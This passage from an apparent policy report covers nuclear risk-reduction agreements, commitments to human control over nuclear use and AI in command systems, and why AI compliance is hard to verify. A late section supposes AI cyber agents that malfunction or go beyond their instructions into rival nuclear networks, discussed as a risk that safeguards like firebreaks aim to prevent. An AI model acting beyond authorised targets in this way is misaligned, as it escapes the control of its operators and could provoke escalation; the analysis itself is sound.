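The pledge had one small practical benefit. The United States set its missiles to land in the open ocean, so a missile launched by a technical fault might do no harm. But the pledge did nothing to stop a leader from ordering an attack after a false warning. Yeltsin received such a warning, the Norwegian rocket alarm, less than eight months after the pledge took effect.

The 1994 detargeting agreement's main use was political. It gave Clinton and Yeltsin a simple way to tell their publics that the Cold War was over, and Clinton often said in speeches that no Russian missiles were pointed at American children. It was also easy to copy, and Clinton made a similar promise with the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, in 1998, when their governments could agree on little else about nuclear weapons. Promises about AI in command posts raise the same difficulty.

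### The joint warning centre

After the 1995 alarm, Clinton and Yeltsin looked for a way to help officers during a false warning. In June 2000 the two countries agreed to build a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Sixteen Americans and 19 Russians would have worked there together around the clock, sharing what each country's warning systems detected. An officer puzzled by an unexpected rocket could have asked a counterpart what the other country's sensors showed.

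The centre was to cover both countries' long-range missiles first, then add shorter-range missiles and more launches by other countries. An agreement in December 2000 went further, requiring notices before and after launches of space rockets and many smaller missiles.

The centre never opened. Alberque and colleagues report that talks stalled in 2001, when George W. Bush's new administration prioritised missile defence, and that the two sides also argued over funding, legal liability and taxes. Russia refused to carry out the December agreement while the United States continued with missile defences in Europe. The Obama administration tried again, but the effort ended after Russia violated the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles.

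Lawyers could have solved the liability and tax problems if both governments had badly wanted the centre. Sharing live data also reveals more than giving notice of a launch. With a notice, the rival learns about a launch that its satellites will probably see the next day, while live data may show how well the sender's own sensors work and what they miss.

### The Indian missile that landed in Pakistan

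On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace and crashed. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. India did not use its hotlines to tell Pakistan, and did not acknowledge the accident until 48 hours later. Some Pakistani leaders still believe the launch was a deliberate test or provocation.

The heads of operations of the Indian and Pakistani armies had shared a hotline since 1971, and the two foreign ministries had agreed on another in 2005. Under a 2005 agreement, the countries also give each other 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests, but this excludes cruise missiles, and an accidental launch can't be announced in advance. A 2007 agreement on accidents covers those that involve nuclear weapons. Neither agreement applied to India's accidental launch of a BrahMos cruise missile. Only the hotlines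 were suitable, and India chose not to use them.

The flight lasted only a few minutes, so a call would probably have come too late to influence what Pakistani officers did during it. They could still have learned from the call that no second missile was coming. Pakistan held back without that assurance, most likely because a single missile in peacetime did not look like the start of a war. Three years later, during the May 2025 conflict, an accidental launch of the same weapon would have come among many deliberate ones, and Pakistani officers would have had little reason to treat it as a mistake.

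### How much the agreements helped

Governments keep using these agreements when relations are at their worst, which is the best evidence that the agreements have some effect. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, but Moscow said it would continue to announce missile launches. In November 2024 Russia warned the United States shortly before firing its new Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, so American warning crews knew to expect a launch. Alberque and colleagues report no disruptions to the 1988 agreement since it entered into force. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities, which they have promised not to attack, every year since 1992, and in May 2025 their armies used their hotline to arrange a ceasefire.

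The fact that these agreements have lasted does not prove that they work, though. Modest agreements may last because they require little, and states may comply only where they would have behaved that way anyway. Compliance reports are mostly confidential. Nobody can count the wars that a notice prevented, either, because an officer who recognises an announced test does nothing that anyone would record. The message about the *Liberty* is one of the few public cases that show what one side might have feared and how the other dealt with it. Even in that case, Soviet leaders might have waited to see where the aircraft went if they had received no message.

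The agreements have also done little to reduce the fear of deliberate attack. By 1983 the superpowers had the hotline, the Accident Measures Agreement and the rules for ships, yet Soviet intelligence officers still spent the year looking for signs of a surprise strike. A government that expects its rival to lie about an attack will not be much reassured by the rival's notices. The agreements are still useful for dealing with accidents and misread events, the kind of mistake an AI warning system might make, and they place little burden on the governments that sign them.

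### What remains after New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and its end left the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than 50 years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Putin had offered to keep the limits for another year if Washington did too. President Donald Trump did not accept, and hours after the treaty expired he called for a "new, improved, and modernized" one, according to Tandon's AFP report *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* (2026).

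Some restraint may continue informally. Russia said in February that it would hold its forces steady if the United States did. But in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, Liang, Kimball and Flatoff quote a senior American arms control official who said he knew of no such agreement.

The agreements against accidental war never depended on New START. The table gives the most recent public evidence about each.

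| Agreement | Position |
|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | Russia says it remains committed to nuclear crisis communication |
| Accident Measures (1971) | Unlimited duration; in force in January 2020 |
| Incidents at Sea (1972) | Still operating; renews every three years |
| Risk reduction centres (1987) | Still the channel for notices; a bill in Congress would write the American centre into law |
| Launch notification (1988) | In force; neither side has accused the other of breaking it |
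| Strategic exercises (1989) | In force; either side can leave with 12 months' notice |
| Dangerous Military Activities (1989) | In force in January 2020; little recent evidence of use |

The two clauses most closely related to NC3 cover interference with warning systems and with command networks. The public knows less about how the agreements containing these clauses are used today than about the use of the other agreements. On the day New START expired, the United States and Russia agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue that they had suspended in 2021.

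### How little the United States and China have

China and the United States have had a presidential hotline since 1998 and a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008. Either side must ask 48 hours ahead to use the defence link, except in an emergency. Many attempts to use these hotlines have failed, partly because the Communist Party insists on political control over direct contact with Washington. In August 2022 China cut off military talks, and most did not resume until after Xi Jinping met President Joe Biden in November 2023.

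Two 2014 memoranda between the United States and China come closest to the American-Soviet rules. One, with a 2015 supplement, describes safe behaviour for ships and aircraft. It is not binding, and Alberque and colleagues say China refuses to apply it in waters it claims. The other sets up a way to announce major military activities but does not require either country to use it. Leaving aside the crisis channels announced in 2026, no agreement between the two countries has clauses on warning systems and command networks like those in the American-Soviet agreements of 1971 and 1989, and none requires notice of missile launches.

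Chinese officials explain their reluctance by saying that an agreement modelled on the American-Soviet one would treat China and the United States as enemies. Alberque and colleagues add that Beijing fears safety rules would encourage the United States to take more risks near China's coast. This fear has some logic, because the danger of a collision may be part of what keeps American ships and aircraft away. The argument is much weaker for launch notices, which China has exchanged with Russia under an agreement since 2009. For these, China may worry that a notice would show the United States when and where to send ships and aircraft to gather intelligence. China also has less to gain from notices, because American missiles tested over the Pacific don't fly towards it.

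In September 2024, China notified the United States and several other countries before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980. That raised hopes of a regular arrangement, but the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that China gave little notice of a submarine-launched missile test on 6 July 2026. The following month, 41 governments, including the United States, issued the *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, 2026), which called for at least 24 hours' notice of all such launches. Washington has also proposed launch notices and crisis communication among the five oldest nuclear powers, but has not won their agreement.

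On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no timetable for it.

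## The commitment to human control over nuclear use

Since 2022, governments have been making human control commitments, which are public promises that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Some are worded to cover only the final order, while others cover the warnings and advice that lead up to it. Trump and Xi discussed who should control military AI on the same day that they and Putin promised to talk about nuclear risks. An American official later said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved.

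### The American pledge and the texts that followed

In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers the warning and advice a President receives before deciding, and "executing" covers sending the order and launching the missiles. The promise allows AI in any of these steps, as long as a person approves the critical ones.

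Britain, France and the United States had made a similar promise that summer in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognises them, China and Russia as nuclear-weapon states and obliges all five to pursue disarmament. The three governments promised "human control and involvement" for the same range of actions, but did not use the American phrase "in the loop". That phrase describes a system that stops until somebody approves the next step, which an engineer can build and test. "Control and involvement" could mean more than that, such as having time to check the evidence, or it could mean only that an officer watches a screen and may intervene.

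Washington then tried to extend the commitment to other countries. In February 2023 it published a draft political declaration on military AI that any government could endorse. The draft included the three-power wording on nuclear weapons, but the version that governments endorsed that November left it out. The wording offered little to the many non-nuclear countries Washington wanted to attract, which may explain why it was removed. Britain, France and the United States remained committed through their 2022 paper, but other nuclear-armed states could no longer make the same commitment by endorsing the declaration.

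The administration turned the pledge into a rule for its own agencies. Its October 2024 framework on AI in national security forbids using AI to remove the human in the loop for actions critical to informing or executing a President's decision to start or end nuclear use. The rule is more useful than a sentence in a strategy document because officials who buy or build software have to follow it, but a later president can withdraw it.

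Congress has done less. A bipartisan 2023 bill would have barred funding for any autonomous system that launched a nuclear weapon without "meaningful human control", but it did not pass on its own. The defence authorisation act for 2025 instead made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Because this policy is law, a president cannot cancel it alone, but it sets no penalty. It focuses on safeguards and the execution of orders, and does not mention the software used to warn a president of an attack. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two broader bills to preserve human judgement and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI. Neither had passed by late November, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an article in The Epoch Times.

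China joined the commitment on 16 November 2024, when Biden met Xi in Lima. According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, the White House said that both leaders had affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and an official Chinese summary included the same point. The leaders also called for care in developing military AI. Even a one-sentence commitment was progress, because the two governments' official talks on nuclear arms had stalled and their first formal talks on AI, held in Geneva that May, had apparently not covered nuclear decisions.

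### What "the decision to use" leaves out

Suppose a state lets one program interpret its satellite and radar data and rate how likely an attack is. No officer reviews the rating before it reaches the president. During a crisis, the program reports an attack with high confidence four minutes after a supposed launch. A second program writes the briefing and offers three options, all nuclear strikes. The president thinks for seven minutes and chooses one.

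This state has kept the promise that Biden and Xi made, because a human made the decision, but it has broken the promise in the American posture review to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing a president's decision. A report of incoming missiles is plainly critical, and the program made it with no human in the loop. If the report was wrong, the president based the decision on false information, despite having full control over it.

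The narrow wording also does not cover what happens after the decision. Once the president has chosen an option, software could assign the missiles, send the order and launch them without a crew, and a government could still say that a human had decided.

Now suppose that an officer must approve the rating before it goes further, but has only one minute and sees only the program's own display. The state also complies with the posture review, since the system cannot proceed without a person, but the officer is in no better position to judge than the Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003. "Human control" arguably requires more than this, though none of the texts defines the term.

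Even the broad wording depends on what a government considers critical. It would surely cover a missile-warning program, but probably not a language model that helped an analyst draft an assessment three weeks earlier, which is the kind of use that worries Shanahan.

### The General Assembly's demand

Non-nuclear states had no part in these promises until they took the subject to the United Nations. Mexico began consultations on a draft General Assembly resolution in July 2025, and Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta joined it as the original sponsors. Mexico's delegate introduced the draft that October in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and stressed that it would cost nothing and create no new body or process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23.

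The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), to give the resolution the first part of its title, has four operative paragraphs:

1. The Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not done so to publish policies and doctrines that put human control into practice, and to state that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also invites them to tell relevant forums how they are doing this, voluntarily and without prejudice to their security.
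3. It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures.
4. It places the subject on the provisional agenda for its 2026 session.

The demand in the resolution's first paragraph is broader than any earlier promise. The American posture review covers critical actions and the Biden–Xi statement covers one decision, but the resolution covers all of NC3, including the parts without AI. Despite the word "demands", a General Assembly resolution of this kind is not legally binding.

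The second paragraph would do more if states followed it, because a published doctrine gives other governments something specific to ask about, such as which steps need a person's approval. But the paragraph is addressed to "nuclear-weapon States", a term the NPT reserves for China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, so India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could say it does not apply to them.

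The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. Six of those nine have nuclear weapons. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained, which would mean that China, India and Pakistan abstained.

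The votes on two other texts that day help to explain the result. The Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in general by 167 votes to 5. Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Burundi opposed that one too, but Britain and France did not. Britain and France therefore objected to something in the nuclear text, not to all UN discussion of military AI. The text on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright, won 119 votes, almost as many as the one on nuclear AI, but 45 countries voted against it. At least 36 of those 45 did not vote against the resolution on nuclear AI. Many countries that reject a ban on nuclear weapons were evidently unwilling to oppose human control over them, even if they would not vote for it.

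The American delegation explained its vote on the general resolution by warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", as Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024, under Biden. Klare considers the American vote against the nuclear resolution consistent with the outlook in this warning, but the warning was not about that resolution. Japan, which abstained on the nuclear text, said that it had considered the balance between AI's opportunities and risks, according to an NHK report republished by TRANSCEND Media Service as *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*.

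Britain and France had already promised most of what the resolution calls for, and its preamble quotes their promise with approval. Its wording suggests why they might still have opposed it. The resolution repeatedly describes human control as a stopgap until nuclear weapons are eliminated, and its preamble states that reducing nuclear risks is no substitute for disarmament. It extends human control from critical actions to entire systems. It would also have other governments discuss how nuclear powers run their command systems, which those powers prefer to keep to themselves or discuss privately with one another. These reasons are inferred from the text, but they fit ORF's explanation of the vote.

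The non-nuclear states that sponsored the resolution want a promise about who gives the final order to appear in published doctrine, with some account of how it works, and to lead towards disarmament. Mexico told the committee that eliminating nuclear weapons was the only guarantee against the risk they pose. The resolution presents some of its supporters with an awkward choice, because governments may feel less pressure to give up nuclear weapons that are carefully supervised. The sponsors dealt with this by putting "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" into each of the first three operative paragraphs. The phrase makes it easier for supporters of disarmament to vote for the resolution, and harder for nuclear powers.

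The resolution on military AI in general led to a meeting in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, where governments and private organisations discussed the subject for the first time under UN auspices, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The nuclear resolution provided for no similar meeting, only a place on the 2026 agenda. An agenda item allows a debate and a new draft but requires neither, and it is unclear whether the 2026 session adopted a successor resolution.

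### The treaty conference, the five powers and India

The 2026 NPT review conference was another chance to turn national promises into a shared one. Nearly every country belongs to the treaty, and its members meet about every five years to review it. They try to adopt a final document by consensus, so a single objection can stop it. The 2026 conference ended in May without one, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so anything delegates drafted there about AI has no agreed standing. The two previous conferences, in 2015 and 2022, also ended without a final document, so the paper in which Britain, France and the United States made their pledge never became part of an agreed outcome either.

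Even if the treaty's members had agreed on a final document with language on human control, it would not have applied to four of the nine nuclear-armed states. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The five recognised nuclear powers have also held their own consultations since 2009. In January 2022 they jointly affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also reaffirmed that they were not aiming nuclear weapons at one another, repeating a promise that could not be verified when it was made in 1994. They did not mention AI. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly invited China and Russia to match the three-power pledge on human control and said that such a statement by all five would be very welcome.

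Six months later, China made a more narrowly worded commitment, and only jointly with the United States. In resolution 80/23, the General Assembly cited the American–Chinese commitment and a British–French one, neither of which included Russia. The resolution no longer named the United States alongside Britain and France, although it had signed the same text in 2022, and gave no reason for the omission.

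India added its own promise on 19 October 2026, when Manish Tewari, a member of parliament speaking for India in the UN disarmament debate, said India's position was that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". He acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions". News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) presents this as a call for a human in the loop, but Tewari's words, like the Biden–Xi statement, cover only the decision and not the warning or advice behind it.

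Tewari combined it with other proposals that would affect nuclear command more directly. India said it was ready to turn its no-first-use policy into a multilateral legal commitment. It also continues to support taking weapons off high alert, the subject of a UN resolution it has sponsored since 1998. A state that cannot launch within minutes has less need for software that speeds up decisions, so lower alert levels might do as much for human control as a promise about AI. But a state that fears losing its missiles in a first strike would give up much more by lowering alert levels than by making such a promise.

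### What Trump and Xi are said to have agreed

The Trump administration opposed both UN resolutions on military AI but kept discussing the subject with China. When Xi visited the White House in September 2026, he said the two countries should ensure AI "is always under human control", according to DNA's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. He also asked for regular contact between the two armed forces to help prevent crises. Before the meeting, Trump had said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

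The summit led to a channel for discussing AI incidents and a memorandum on military crises. The incident channel could help if, for example, an autonomous system crossed a border by mistake and its owner wanted to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. It is closer to the hotlines and notices of the Cold War than to a human control commitment, since a government can use it without changing what it automates. It also works only if somebody answers, which has been a problem with earlier American–Chinese hotlines.

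Two months later Trump and Xi met again, on the edge of the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The evidence for what they agreed about military AI on 19 November comes mainly from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who described it to the television channel CNBC the next day. Bessent used "SI", short for super intelligence, the administration's name for AI. He gave the agreement in three forms:

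- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

The first of these promises covers every military decision, even minor ones such as which of two drones should refuel, but its wording accepts that AI will make some of them as long as a person is involved. The other two cover only major actions. Bessent was answering questions on television, so it would be unwise to read his words as closely as a treaty's, but there is no treaty to consult. The understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

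China's account is more limited. Its official news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both this account and Bessent's. Xinhua described a proposal by Xi, not an agreement, and the quoted words do not mention military decisions or nuclear weapons. The 2024 statement had stronger support because the White House and the Chinese government each included the same point about nuclear weapons in an official summary.

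At a press conference, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and also said that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent saw no conflict between the two because he thought keeping a human involved had nothing to do with competition. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would first have to agree on which operations are "major" and how much a person must do to count as involved.

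None of Bessent's three sentences mentions nuclear weapons. The understanding presumably covers a nuclear strike, which is a major military action, but it does not repeat the explicit 2024 sentence. The Trump administration has not publicly disowned that sentence, and Bessent's account is consistent with it.

The new understanding could go further than the nuclear promises in one respect. Suppose a swarm of drones carrying ordinary explosives searched for a rival's mobile nuclear missiles and attacked them without a human decision. This could well breach a promise that AI will not carry out major military actions alone, even though it would not breach a promise about the use of nuclear weapons. Such an attack is also one of the most likely ways for a conventional war to make a nuclear power fear for its arsenal. The scenario is plausible. In September Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon,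 announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces also want AI to speed up their decisions, and that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless their governments define which decisions people must make.

The understanding on AI is separate from the declaration that Trump and Xi later made with Putin in Shenzhen. Bessent attributed the understanding only to Trump and Xi, so it is not evidence that Russia has accepted human control.

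### Who is bound, and what would count as a breach

The table sets the promises side by side. The last column asks whether they would cover the unreviewed missile warning in the earlier example.

| Promise | Made by | What people must keep | Covers the warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posture review, 2022 | United States | A place in the loop for critical actions before and after the decision | Yes |
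| Three-power paper, 2022 | Britain, France, United States | Control of and involvement in the same actions | Yes |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | China, United States | Control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | General Assembly, against the votes of six nuclear-armed states | Control and oversight of all NC3 | Yes |
| UN statement, October 2026 | India | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
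| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | China and the United States, by Bessent's account | Involvement in military decisions, or in major ones | Unclear |

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have committed in some form to human control over nuclear use. The other four, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, appear in the table only as voters on the resolution. Nothing in the table binds a state under international law. The 2024 US statute is legally binding within the United States, but no other government can invoke it.

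Frequent repetition can still turn a promise into a norm, a standard that governments expect one another to meet. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink argued in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) that a new norm tends to spread quickly once about a third of all states have adopted it, provided they include the states without which the norm would be pointless. The 118 states that voted for resolution 80/23 make up 61 per cent of UN members. But the essential states for this norm are the nine with nuclear weapons, and if RSIS is right, none of them voted for the resolution. The vote shows what the other countries expect but is weak evidence of what the nuclear powers will do.

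The nuclear powers' statements outside the UN are better evidence. Two American administrations that disagree about most AI policy have endorsed human involvement. China accepted a sentence on nuclear decisions despite its long resistance to nuclear arms talks, and Xi has since spoken of human control at two summits with a different American president. India's statement was not part of a bargain with a rival. The states that voted against the resolution have not defended a right to let machines decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

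States agree most easily on the version of the commitment that constrains them least, which is human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Most would keep that decision in human hands anyway, out of self-interest. China and India have accepted this version but not limits on AI in warning or advice, where armed forces have more to gain from it. The narrow version need not displace the broader American wording, which the Biden administration had put into its framework only three weeks before the Biden–Xi statement and which remained in place afterward. But if leaders come to regard "humans will decide" as the whole norm, they may think they have dealt with the problem while software determines more of the information that the human decision-maker sees.

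The phrase "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" also leaves unclear whether a state can comply by deciding in advance. If the Soviet Perimeter system was fully automatic, as Korobushin described, a Russian official could claim that people kept control because they chose to activate it. An American could answer that nobody decided to launch at the moment of launch. The posture review's wording comes closer to settling the dispute, since a launch that needs no human approval has no person in the loop for executing it. The American system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed would raise the same dispute.

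Customary international law can bind states without a treaty, but only if states follow a practice consistently and do so because they believe the law requires it. Outsiders cannot observe the practice here because governments keep their command systems secret, and six nuclear-armed states have voted against even a non-binding demand for human control. It is therefore hard to argue that human control is already a legal duty.

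A breach would probably become public only through a leak, a defector or an accident. Exposure could still damage a government that had promised human control, because it would have to explain to allies, voters and its own officers why it had lied. The damage would be smaller if the government could argue that it had kept to the wording, which is easier with the narrow promise than with the broad one. The promise may have more effect inside a government, where officials can cite it against a plan for automatic launch and contractors have less reason to propose one. This effect depends on officials knowing about the commitment and being free to object, which outsiders can judge much better in Washington, London or Paris than in Moscow or Beijing.

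## Further limits on AI and how compliance could be checked

Governments have sometimes solved the problem of detecting breaches of missile limits by admitting inspectors. Whether inspections could also work for AI depends largely on what else the inspectors would see.

### Why a state may refuse an inspection it would pass

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse open inspections because an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. Their argument addresses why rivals keep arming when they could often save money by agreeing to the balance of power that an arms race would give them anyway. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, but that doesn't explain why a state wouldn't remove the fear by letting its rival inspect wherever it liked.

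An agreement therefore has to meet two conditions. Inspectors must be likely enough to detect cheating that it isn't worth attempting. They must also not learn so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

A simplified version of the first condition needs three quantities. Let G be what a state gains by cheating undetected, L what it loses if its rival catches it, and d the chance of being caught. Cheating doesn't pay if d × L is greater than (1 − d) × G, which means that

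**d > G / (G + L)**

If G and L are both 10, the chance of detection must be above 50 per cent. For the second condition, if the agreement is worth 20 to the inspecting state, that state will keep it as long as the secrets it learns would be worth less than 20 in a war or an arms race. The table gives invented figures for a missile factory and the software in a command post.

| Inspection | Factory: chance of catching a cheat | Factory: value of secrets revealed | Software: chance of catching a cheat | Software: value of secrets revealed |
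|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only satellites and spies | 20% | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| Limited visits | 60% | 8 | 10% | 15 |
| Full access | 95% | 35 | 60% | 90 |

Limited visits to the factory satisfy both sides, but no level of software inspection does. Limited visits to inspect the software are safe but would miss nine in ten cases of cheating, while full access would reveal secrets worth more than four times as much as the agreement.

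Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing useful to an attacker, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could admit as many inspectors as its rival needed. The most important factor is which other secrets lie close to what the inspectors have come to check.

The historical cases support this fairly well. Between the world wars, battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could count them, and the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces did need inspectors. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because they would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to protect it from Germany.

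In Iraq in the 1990s, inspectors looking for banned weapons wanted to enter presidential palaces and question the office that had concealed the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam Hussein. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping Saddam's opponents in Iraq. Iraq obstructed the inspectors even though, as investigators later found, it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman believe there would have been no war in 2003 without this conflict between openness and security. That is hard to show, because the United States was already trying to overthrow Saddam and may have had other reasons to invade. But the case is a good warning against treating a refused inspection as proof of guilt.

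American and Soviet negotiators found a way around the problem in the 1987 treaty that eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but its officials then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. Instead, the United States devised a sensor for a single missile factory, which could detect whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Nobody has yet built an equivalent for checking the software in a command post.

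### Why software is harder to check

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), use two factors to explain why some technologies are much harder to limit than others. The first is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. If they look alike, inspectors have to look closely. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of the armed forces and the economy. If it is used throughout both, close inspection exposes a great deal beyond the technology itself. Agreements are least likely to succeed when the uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is deeply integrated.

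AI used in nuclear command can be hard to tell apart from civilian AI, and military and civilian users can share the same system. A program that recognises the heat of a missile launch may share most of its code with one that spots forest fires. A single language model may serve a bank, a hospital and a general's staff. A missile silo, by contrast, has no civilian use and stands apart from other buildings.

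Inspectors would learn little by reading a trained model's internal values, so they would have to test the program, using realistic data about what the owner's warning sensors can and cannot see. The owner could also install a different version as soon as the inspectors left. A digital fingerprint, a short number computed from a file, would reveal any later change to the program without revealing the program itself. But inspectors could use it only on the computers they were allowed to examine, so it would not rule out a second system running elsewhere.

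Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could carry out inspections and report only whether a state had complied. Both rivals would have to trust it to be impartial, competent and discreet, and it is hard to think of anyone whom both Washington and Beijing would let into a nuclear command post. Saltini and Pan (2024) conclude in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that there is no simple way to verify promises of human control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries may have no way to verify them at all.

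These difficulties are greatest for a general rule about AI in NC3. A narrower rule can work better if it covers something people can see or something a state would want to do anyway. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that the principle of human launch authority will be meaningful only if cooperative agreements turn it into operational safeguards. Specialists have proposed several such safeguards.

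### Keeping AI agents out of nuclear networks

In September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, an American and a Chinese scholar published proposals on AI and national security. Melanie Sisson works at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang at Fudan University in Shanghai. Both take part in a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, neither government has publicly endorsed their ideas.

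Sisson wants only people to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes a red line against AI that attacks nuclear command systems on its own, along with protection for energy, finance and healthcare. A person could still order an attack on a nuclear network under Sisson's rule, and apparently under Jiang's red line too.

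A government that found hostile code in its command network might fear that it was the start of a first strike, and might have only minutes to decide whether its rival was trying to disarm it. But the code might also have come from a program that had malfunctioned, gone beyond its instructions or fallen under somebody else's control. Sisson's and Jiang's rules are meant to prevent such unintended intrusions.

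The victim of an intrusion can examine the code and sometimes trace its owner, but cannot tell whether a person approved the attack. So a state that ordered an attack could blame its software, and a state whose software acted without approval would struggle to prove it. If states complied and kept their agents under good control, each remaining intrusion would also be more alarming because most would be deliberate, just as an unannounced missile launch is more alarming when states announce nearly all launches.

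It is also unclear what counts as starting an attack. Suppose an officer authorises an AI agent to explore a rival's military networks for a month, and on the twentieth day the agent enters one that carries nuclear orders. The officer started the operation but never chose that target. Jiang therefore urges the two governments to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they don't use the same words for different degrees of automation.

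Talks on autonomous weapons offer some material for a definition. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 UN report in which states said a human operator should be able to limit the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the scale of an operation, change its objectives, and stop it. For a cyber agent, this could mean a named network, an expiry date and a working off switch. But states aren't close to agreement even on ordinary weapons. Russia considers it inappropriate to discuss degrees of human involvement, and the United States prefers the term "human judgement" to "human control".

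A ban on all intrusions into nuclear command networks, whoever ordered them, would be clearer, because the victim would only need to identify the intruder. It would also go further than the 1971 and 1989 US-Soviet clauses on interference. But governments would be reluctant to accept it, because it would rule out spying they value.

Either rule depends on knowing which networks are nuclear. Many ordinary military networks also serve nuclear forces, so an agent could enter one without knowing that it does. A state could give its rival a list of networks to avoid, but the list would be just as useful for planning an attack. It would be safer for each state to separate its nuclear networks from the rest, which would also reduce the risk of accidental entry.

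Technical barriers could support the rule. Daryl Kimball, in Arms Control Today, recommends that nuclear powers hold talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, from the Russian news site Pravda.Ru, mentions "data diodes", which let information travel in only one direction, but does not name the experts behind the proposal. A one-way link from intelligence computers to a command centre would prevent an intruder from copying secrets out or steering an attack from outside, but false data could still come in. Such hardware is attractive because it protects its owner even if the rival does not intend to keep its word.

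### A hotline for AI incidents

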